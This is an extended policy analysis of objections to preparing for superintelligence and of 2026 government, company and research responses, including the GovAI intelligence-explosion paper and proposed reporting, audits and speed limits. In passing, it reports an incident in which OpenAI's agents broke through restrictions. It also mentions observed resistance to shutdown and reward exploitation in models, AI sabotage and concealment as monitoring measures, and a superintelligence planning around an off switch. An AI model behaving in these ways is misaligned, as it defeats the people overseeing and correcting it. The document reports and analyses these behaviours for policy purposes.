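The Council had also asked researchers how a government might recognise that AGI was getting close. According to the passages that MIRI reproduces, the researchers suggested watching for systems that could handle broader and less structured tasks, a single method that replaced several specialised ones, and learning that carried over from one problem to another. The last two have largely happened. The Council described a field in which each application seemed to need its own methods, but developers now train one language model that can prove theorems, write software and argue about politics. Progress on unstructured tasks has been slower. The researchers' example was a robot that could do routine housecleaning as well as a person, which also requires a capable body.

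Forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did then. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers could be wrong by years, and the Council's position would still not hold. A government that wanted to ignore superintelligence because it is far off would now need good evidence that AGI is at least ten years away, and the measurements from 2026 do not provide it.

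### Harms that are already happening

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training AI more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it, and that the reaction revealed an identity-based conflict between people worried about AI's current effects and people worried about its future power.

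The critics included the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. A 2016 submission to the White House had given an example of a harm that, unlike those of superintelligence, was not hypothetical. Software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend was twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as high-risk.

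Bender has kept this view as AI has improved. In the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* together, reject a framing of AI that they think enthusiasts and "doomers" share. In May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender described companies' warnings as a way of drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

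Established institutions have made milder versions of the objection. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive". A British House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the committee would not rule out catastrophe, partly because nobody had early-warning indicators for it. The paper also criticises both sides of the debate for neglecting poorer countries, where AI's immediate effects may be worst.

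In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether worry about superintelligence crowds out worry about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the last and largest experiment, the headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their concern about immediate harms did not fall. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

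In the second experiment, however, the frightening headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop was just short of statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, and the larger experiment that followed found no such drop. So the distraction objection is probably wrong about public opinion, at least in the short run.

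Critics such as Gebru are mainly worried about regulators and money, though, and reading five headlines is a poor model of how years of debate affect a legislature. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the institute that organised the pause letter, offer some evidence about politicians. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Both leaders had heard the warnings and still dealt with present harms, but these cases don't show how much more they might have done without the warnings.

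Whether alarm about superintelligence draws attention away from present harms depends largely on whether it increases the total attention that AI receives. Suppose a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms. If it moves 20 of those hours to superintelligence, present harms lose 20. If alarm instead persuades it to spend 200 hours on AI, with 60 on superintelligence, present harms gain 40. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the optimistic view that concern about one danger of AI usually adds to concern about others. Nobody seems to have measured how parliaments' hours on AI have changed in practice.

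However, a government has less room for top priorities than for debate. It can set up a small monitoring office without taking staff away from investigating biased software, but it can't make superintelligence a top priority without moving something else down the list. The distraction objection therefore applies with much more force to the strong conclusion. Public support for that ranking may also be hard to find. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation.

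### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also objected to the pause letter. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, they agreed that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real problems but thought the letter had misdescribed all three. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues instead that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control.

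Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and the adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own limits on speed. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, since people won't trust an AI with major jobs until it has worked reliably in minor ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that giving a powerful AI the right goals is not the only way to control it. Its operators can restrict what it has access to, monitor it, install automatic cut-offs and keep people in charge of important decisions.

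They argue that because nobody can predict what AI will do, governments should build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, for example by strengthening cyberdefences. They also argue that governments should be wary of restricting who may develop AI. Restrictions are hard to enforce, and if they concentrate AI in a few companies, a failure at one of them could affect everyone.

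The point about adoption is a good reason to expect hospitals and factories to change slowly, but it applies only weakly to AI research, because AI companies can start using a new model as soon as they have trained it. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin in those companies before most of the economy had adopted AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would still help afterwards, because fewer factories and weapons would already be under AI control when a superintelligence appeared.

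Control has a mixed record so far. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents showed that the usual restrictions can fail even at a leading developer. But people could investigate what had happened, which is how resilience is supposed to work. Resilience works much less well when nobody can reverse the loss. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after an attack, but people could not restore their control over the future that way if they lost it.

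Other writers have argued more simply that people will have many chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would depend on them for energy and chips until the whole economy could run without people. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.

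Swoboda and colleagues don't trust chances to intervene after a superintelligence exists, because it could persuade people, earn money and plan around an off switch. They find earlier chances more promising. But someone has to notice each chance and have the authority to use it, and a company racing its competitors has reasons not to. If people's safety depends on stopping at the right moment, that is a reason for governments to prepare, and perhaps to do more than monitor.

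In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with opponents from the AI Futures Project, accepting that a strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Both sides also wanted governments to be able to track what AI companies are doing. Their main remaining disagreement is about whether such an AGI is coming soon.

### Companies that warn about their own products

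Many people are suspicious of AI companies that say their products might destroy humanity but keep building them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) asks them, "Then why are you racing to build it?" When technology executives signed a statement about extinction in 2023, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

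A company could gain publicity from alarm about its product, since a product that might end the world sounds impressive. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) suggests that alarming stories about AI may be "the best advertising money can't buy". One example is a story about GPT-4 that OpenAI published in the model's system card, a document describing its training and failures. OpenAI left out the prompts and human interventions behind the model's behaviour.

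Large developers can also gain from regulation. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year takes a thousandth of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but all the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers, but then the rule won't cover a small developer that builds something dangerous.

Businesses don't all benefit from warnings about AI. spinellis.gr's *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued in 2023 that the pause letter would hurt OpenAI, then the leader, and give its competitors time to catch up. In 2016 the Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses, tried to calm fears of AI. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually protected themselves by playing down the risks of their products. They also say that many academics and others with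 no company to promote signed the 2023 statement.

If companies' motives would lead them to issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, the warnings are not evidence for or against it and should not change a minister's estimate of the risk. That estimate should depend on the arguments and on tests by outsiders. Outsiders often need the companies' permission to run those tests, so people who distrust the companies have a particularly good reason to want governments to have their own access.

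### Lost benefits and the lead over rivals

The 2016 submissions describe many ways AI might benefit people. The Chamber of Commerce hoped AI would reduce medical errors, which it blamed for over 250,000 American deaths a year. Engine, which represents startups, warned that worries about the sentient machines of science fiction could hold back ordinary products. William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, argued that developers make AI safer by experimenting with it, so restrictions could reduce safety as well as progress.

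Delay does have victims. If AI could prevent a tenth of the deaths from medical errors, keeping it out of American hospitals for a year would cost 25,000 lives. Suppose a year's delay to AI in general cost 10 million lives worldwide. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 0.00125,

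or about 1 in 800. For someone who puts the risk at several percent, a year that cut it by a tenth would pass easily. For someone who puts it at 0.1 percent, even a year that removed the whole risk would not be worth those lives.

A government could avoid much of this loss by restricting only the most general systems, or only their use in building successors, and leaving medical software alone. But general models now do much of the useful work too. Rinehart's point about experimenting is right for products whose failures people can survive and study, but it depends on people getting another attempt.

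Rivalry between countries is a harder problem. Engine told the White House that America had led the revolutions in personal computers and the internet, and that policy would decide whether it led in AI. That aim still shaped American policy in March 2026. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes a plan from President Trump that accepted some regulation, such as child safety measures, but sought American "dominance" in AI, fast construction of data centres and limits on states' power to make their own rules.

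Restraint by one country can increase the danger to everyone if a less careful rival takes the lead. Suppose the leading country's AGI would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 10 percent chance. If the leader is 80 percent likely to finish first, the total risk is 6 percent. A pause for safety work would halve the risk from the leader's AGI but give the rival time to catch up.

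| | Chance that the rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 20 percent | 6 percent |
| Pause, rival far behind | 40 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Pause, rival close behind | 60 percent | 7 percent |

The objection is therefore correct in some circumstances, but a government can't tell whether it is in them without knowing how far ahead it is and how careful its rival would be. Collecting that information is part of what the weak conclusion recommends. A country that assumes the worst about its rival without checking will race whether or not the assumption is right. Being first is also worth little if the winner can't control what it has built, because an AI indifferent to people would treat the winner's citizens no better than anyone else.

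### Waiting until there is something useful to do

Obama made a relaxed case for waiting in a 2016 interview. He saw some prudence in working out which benchmarks would show that general intelligence was approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" could figure it out (MIRI reproduces the passage). They would know more about the technology and could design better rules.

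Waiting would have avoided some mistakes. Detailed rules written in 2016 would have targeted game-playing systems like AlphaGo and might have missed language models. This is still a good reason not to write rules that depend on how today's models work.

But governments can fund research as well as make rules. In its submission that year, the Future of Humanity Institute listed four research problems that it considered ready for funding: how to supervise an AI when feedback is scarce, how to interrupt one without giving it a reason to resist, how to stop it exploiting flaws in its reward, and how to learn what people value from their behaviour. Researchers have since found several of these problems in real models, including resistance to shutdown and the exploitation of scoring rules. The work applied to later systems because it concerned faults that almost any goal-directed AI might have,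 whatever its design. In 2026, AI agents are already reducing some measurable faults in small models, so it is much harder to argue that there is no useful research to fund.

### Which objections depend on long timelines

Recent progress has weakened some of these objections and strengthened others.

| Objection | Does it need AGI to be decades away? | Effect of faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too distant to matter | Yes | Much weaker |
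| Later generations can deal with it | Yes | Much weaker |
| The right policies are the same either way | Partly | Weaker, because AI is now speeding up its own development and governments can measure this |
| AI spreads slowly and stays controllable | Partly | Weaker inside AI companies, less changed elsewhere |
| Present harms deserve the attention | No | Little changed |
| Alarm serves large companies | No | Little changed |
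| Restriction forfeits benefits | No | Stronger, because the benefits are larger and closer |
| Restriction hands the lead to a rival | No | Stronger, because a lead of a few months matters more |

People who agreed with the White House in 2016 because AGI seemed decades away have good reason to reconsider, though those who agreed because of rivalry with other countries may now be more convinced. The two objections that have become stronger are both objections to slowing AI down, and neither is a reason for a government to know less about what its companies are building.

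## What governments have been asked to do and what they have done

In 2014, people who worried about superintelligence asked governments for horizon scanning and independent reviews. By September 2026, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those asking governments to consider a speed limit on AI. Governments have responded mainly with rules on testing and incident reporting, and few of their laws and declarations mention AI that improves AI.

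### From research grants to tools for slowing down

In its 2016 response to the White House's request for information, MIRI mainly asked for funding for technical research. It named three areas: giving AI goals that match what people intend, making AI pursue those goals reliably, and making AI safe even if its design contains errors. Its smaller suggestions included research on confirming that a system is still safe after it changes itself, and a theory of how an AI should reason about such changes.

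MIRI advised against "broad regulatory interventions" because experts disagreed so much about AI's future and AI research could save lives in the meantime. But it wanted policymakers to discourage a race between developers by encouraging them to work together, perhaps across borders. MIRI's advice was close in practice to the White House's conclusion that year that superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. MIRI's leaders have since come to favour an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

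In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option of slowing down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. One signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

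RAND made a similar recommendation in its proposed "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States, which has national advantage as one of its aims (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). Nobody knows how the next stage of AI will go, so RAND advises spending money now to keep several responses possible. The money would help fund technology for verifying agreements with other countries, as well as emergency plans. An official who cares mostly about staying ahead of China could accept this advice without being convinced that superintelligence is near.

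### The GovAI paper

The most detailed request came on 28 September 2026 from a group led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the University of Cambridge. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that preparing for an intelligence explosion should be an urgent priority at the highest levels of government. This is the strong conclusion, but many of their proposals would also make sense under the weak one.

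The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and the writer of *Import AI*; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who co-chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The economist Anton Korinek lists affiliations with both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. Dawn Song is listed under the University of California, Berkeley, but Jeong Seung-pil (2026), at the Korean news site iNews24, identifies Song as a vice-president at Meta. The paper does not commit its authors' employers to anything, and readers who distrust warnings from AI companies may give these names little weight. But the paper also proposes putting inspectors inside those companies, which is some evidence that it was not written to promote them.

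Chan, Winter and colleagues think that AI's contribution to AI research has not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but is probably getting close. Their reason for preparing early is that an explosion could happen faster than governments can make policy. They suppose that AI does all the research and that the returns to research stay at the average of three published estimates. The efficiency of AI software then takes 4.5 months to double for the first time, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings take

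4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months,

after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. A year's progress at the old pace would then take about five weeks. New York's law on AI developers, by comparison, takes effect about a year after the governor signed it.

The 17-month figure is far from certain. Two of the three estimates have ranges that include values at which progress would slow down instead. The average also implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, which is hard to believe because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled their output, and the overall returns were the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which is still too fast for a government that starts drafting a law when the explosion begins.

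The paper gives policymakers three aims, the first of which is to find out how far companies have automated AI research. Companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them, so most of the evidence is inside the companies. Governments could require companies to report it. They could also have independent bodies test models before a company uses them internally, or place auditors inside the company. As precedents, the paper cites the American nuclear regulator, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the agency that supervises national banks.

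The second aim is to develop ways to steer or limit an explosion. Companies might have to meet safety conditions before continuing, such as good monitoring of their AI researchers, and run some systems on networks with no outside connection. Governments could prepare to pause particular research jobs in a data centre without shutting it down. They could also pay for work that the market neglects, including AI safety and research on treatments for diseases that attract little funding. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share incident reports, rehearse an explosion in war games, and make clear how they would respond if a rival began one.

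The third aim is to prepare society for the effects. Governments would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI, and pay for medical defences against engineered diseases. They would also protect the checks on their own power. If AI could do the work of officials and soldiers, a leader would need fewer people's help to break the law. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore suggest requiring government AI to obey the law and giving courts, legislators and citizens AI tools for detecting abuse. Much of this would be useful even if AI never exceeded human ability.

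### What companies would report

A related paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), is much more specific about what the reports could contain. It proposes 14 measures and recommends four for confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. None of the four would be reliable by itself.

| Measure | What a rise could mean | What else could cause a rise |
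|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in major decisions, such as which model to train next | People are giving up control of the research | Staff have become more willing to admit using AI |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | AI needs closer supervision | The company has become better at catching them |
| Share of computing power used to run AI internally | AI is doing more of the research | The company has changed how it classifies its work |
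| Computing as a share of research spending | Machines are replacing researchers | Experiments have become larger or chips dearer |

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on researchers and $8 billion on computing, so computing is 80 percent of the total. If it doubles its computing spending to run larger experiments, that share rises to 89 percent, even though AI does no more of the work. A government could avoid mistaking this rise for automation by also looking at how the company divides its computing between experiments and AI workers. Researchers need the same breakdown to estimate whether progress would speed up or slow down after full automation.

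*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) describes a letter in which Britain's AISI reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. How strongly this suggests automation depends on the price OpenAI put on the agents' work. If it used the price that customers pay, and the computing cost half that, the agents would have cost about as much as the researchers' pay.

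The other measures include the share of AI-produced work that turns out to have faults, broken down by how closely people checked it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would be especially concerned if that share rose while AI took part in more of the important decisions. They would also test a company's supervision by telling an AI to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how many attempts the company's systems catch. The test would show whether a company could catch sabotage, but not how often its AI would try it without being told to.

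Companies may publish strong results and leave out weak ones, so GovAI's proposals include outside auditors as well as reports. Auditors would need to see raw records, because a company could otherwise choose a flattering definition or train its model on the tests. METR's study of Anthropic shows the problem with voluntary access, since Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. A law could require companies to give the government unedited evidence while keeping commercial secrets from competitors. The public would then have to trust the government, and auditors who spent years at one company might become too sympathetic to it.

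### What a speed limit would involve

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of the paper, suggests "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth". The paper itself briefly describes this as a limit on how much capabilities can increase within a given time. It gives neither a number nor a scale for measuring capability.

METR's time horizon is one possible scale. A regulator could, for example, allow the horizon to double no more than once every six months. Public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. Under this rule they could reach about 108 hours a year later, compared with about 270 if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months. A company that kept to its existing pace would reach each permitted doubling in 3.6 months, then have to wait 2.4 months before going further.

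An outside evaluator would have to test the company's unreleased models, because the company could obey the rule with the models it releases while its internal models improved much faster. The tests would also have to be accurate. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a horizon that had exactly doubled might seem to have grown 4.5-fold or to have shrunk slightly. The regulator could then punish a company that had obeyed the rule or miss a serious violation.

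Even an accurate test could cover the wrong abilities. A company might stop improving at the tested tasks and work instead on choosing research directions, which is harder to score and may matter more for an intelligence explosion. A speed limit would require a single measure of AI progress and a precise test for an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to combine greater efficiency and new abilities into such a measure, and they leave the test to future work.

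A single large training run could also exceed the limit before anyone had tested the result. The regulator could then forbid the company to use the model, but the weights would already exist and someone could steal them. To prevent this, the company would have to train in smaller steps and test after each one. That would slow ordinary progress as well as recursive self-improvement.

Limiting the computing power used for automated AI research would be easier to check than limiting what AI systems are able to do, because inspectors can count chips. But the same chips can switch between serving customers and doing research, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for. The limit would also weaken over time. If the computing needed for a given amount of AI work keeps falling at least fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a company could do at least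 four times as much automated research on the same chips after a year.

Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government with the power to set a speed limit could abuse it by slowing every company except its favourite. Because of foreign competition, they also want governments to prepare ways to verify international agreements before anyone negotiates a limit. At the end of 2026, a legislature could require company reporting using existing measures, but a speed limit is still mostly a research project.

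### Which official texts mention self-improvement

An official text can support attention to AI risk without addressing self-improvement, the step that makes this argument distinctive. For example, a rule on loss of control might cover a customer's runaway software agent but not an AI that is training its successor.

| Text | Legal force | Does it mention self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | No, only problems of control |
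| Expert report on AGI for former UN General Assembly presidents, 2025 | None | Yes, briefly |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Not in its rules on internal use, which cover loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Not in its rules on internal use, which cover loss of control |
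| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Not in its main reported duties |
| National leaders' call, September 2026 | None | No, only control |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Not in its main reported commitments |
| Prime Minister Burnham's statement, November 2026 | None | Yes |

The European code addresses self-improving AI most directly. Companies that sign it must assess the risk of losing control of their most capable models, and the code lists self-improvement and AI that creates or improves other AI among the possible causes. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that the Act also highlights AI that develops better AI as a concern, as did an American national security memorandum.

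But the Act may not apply inside AI companies, where self-improvement would happen. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), the law does not clearly state that it covers models a company uses only internally, but it could cover them, except for AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company could argue that an AI that does only AI research fits that exception.

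American state laws are clearer about internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds nearly identical provisions in California and New York. Large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must review these assessments before using a new model extensively inside the company, and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. When they report an incident that involved internal use, they must say so.

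The reports these laws require could include the information GovAI wants, but the laws don't specify it. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that existing compulsory reporting either covers automated AI research poorly or does not list which indicators companies must report. A company could therefore submit every summary on time without stating how much of its research AI does. The state could require this information by adding a few indicators to the summaries companies already have to send.

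Penalties may also be too small to influence a large company. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.002 percent of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. New York will require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The AI Futures Project predicts that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, before the first compulsory audit.

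### Declarations and their signatories

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A few days earlier, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak described loss of control to a superintelligence as an unlikely but extreme risk, and said people did not need to be "losing sleep over" it. The Bletchley Declaration was similarly cautious, warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed it, including both the United States and China. Neither country signed either of the 2026 declarations in the table.

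In 2025, an expert panel chaired by Jerome Glenn warned the UN's council of former General Assembly presidents that AGI could arrive within the decade and escape human control. The panel asked for a special General Assembly session, a global observatory, a system for certifying safe AGI, and consideration of a UN convention and agency. Glenn had once made self-editing part of the definition of AGI, but the panel's definition, given in the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), is based on ability and does not require an AGI to edit its own code. If an AI kept changing, its certificate would be hard to rely on unless inspectors retested it after each important change.

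In September 2026, national leaders took up the idea of an agency. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. It also calls for companies to test models with independent evaluators before deployment, and for countries to share reports of serious incidents. It does not mention self-improvement. One of the thresholds could cover AI that does AI research, but the signatories would still have to agree on it.

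Reports differ on how many countries signed. The list published on 21 September has 22 names. One is Ursula von der Leyen, for the European Commission, and two are the president and the prime minister of Finland, so the names represent 20 countries and the Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the total at 21 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, or another country may have joined, since the call was open to further signatures. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

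Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, so the call does not cover all the leading developers.

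Britain's position has changed a good deal since Sunak's speech. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was near a "dangerous tipping point" and could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Josh Self, *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*, 2026). *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) describes this as a warning about recursive self-improvement. AISI had just told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

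*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, states the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The provisions on human oversight could include a limit on AI that builds AI, but Burnham would have to persuade other governments to accept one. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the warning has not yet led to new duties for companies in Britain.

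### What the critics want added

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the September call but thought it left out the most urgent measure. The institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), argues in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* that governments should press companies to restrict the practice until researchers find a way to make it safe. Brakel attributes the same demand to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. A restriction would apply while a company was developing a model, whereas a test before public release might come months after the company had started using that model to build its successor.

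The proposed restriction on recursive self-improvement would be hard to turn into a rule. Nearly every large AI company uses AI to write code, so a ban on any use of AI in AI research would stop much of the industry. A ban on training a successor without human approval would be narrower, but a manager could approve each step without understanding it. The proposal also includes no test for whether research has made recursive self-improvement safe. Without one, a temporary restriction could become permanent, or end as soon as companies declared the problem solved.

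Brakel also asks for binding independent oversight and investment in hardware that could verify compliance with a future agreement between the United States and China. Such hardware might let each country check how the other was using its chips without learning its secrets. Brakel insists that governments must not shield companies from liability in return for their accepting inspectors. A company that could not be sued after passing an inspection would have less reason to fix any danger the inspectors had missed.

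At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, asked countries to set safeguards on the technology their companies were building. AsiaOne's *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed rival technology blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models. Such models would let more countries share the benefits, but no government could recall one after release, and a speed limit would be very hard to enforce on people who could modify the model themselves.

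OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so the US government's refusal matters more than any missing signature on the September call. The other signatories can test the models these companies sell in their countries, but they cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in California. California can require reports from that laboratory, and New York and Illinois will soon have similar laws. President Trump's March 2026 plan would limit the states' power to make such rules.
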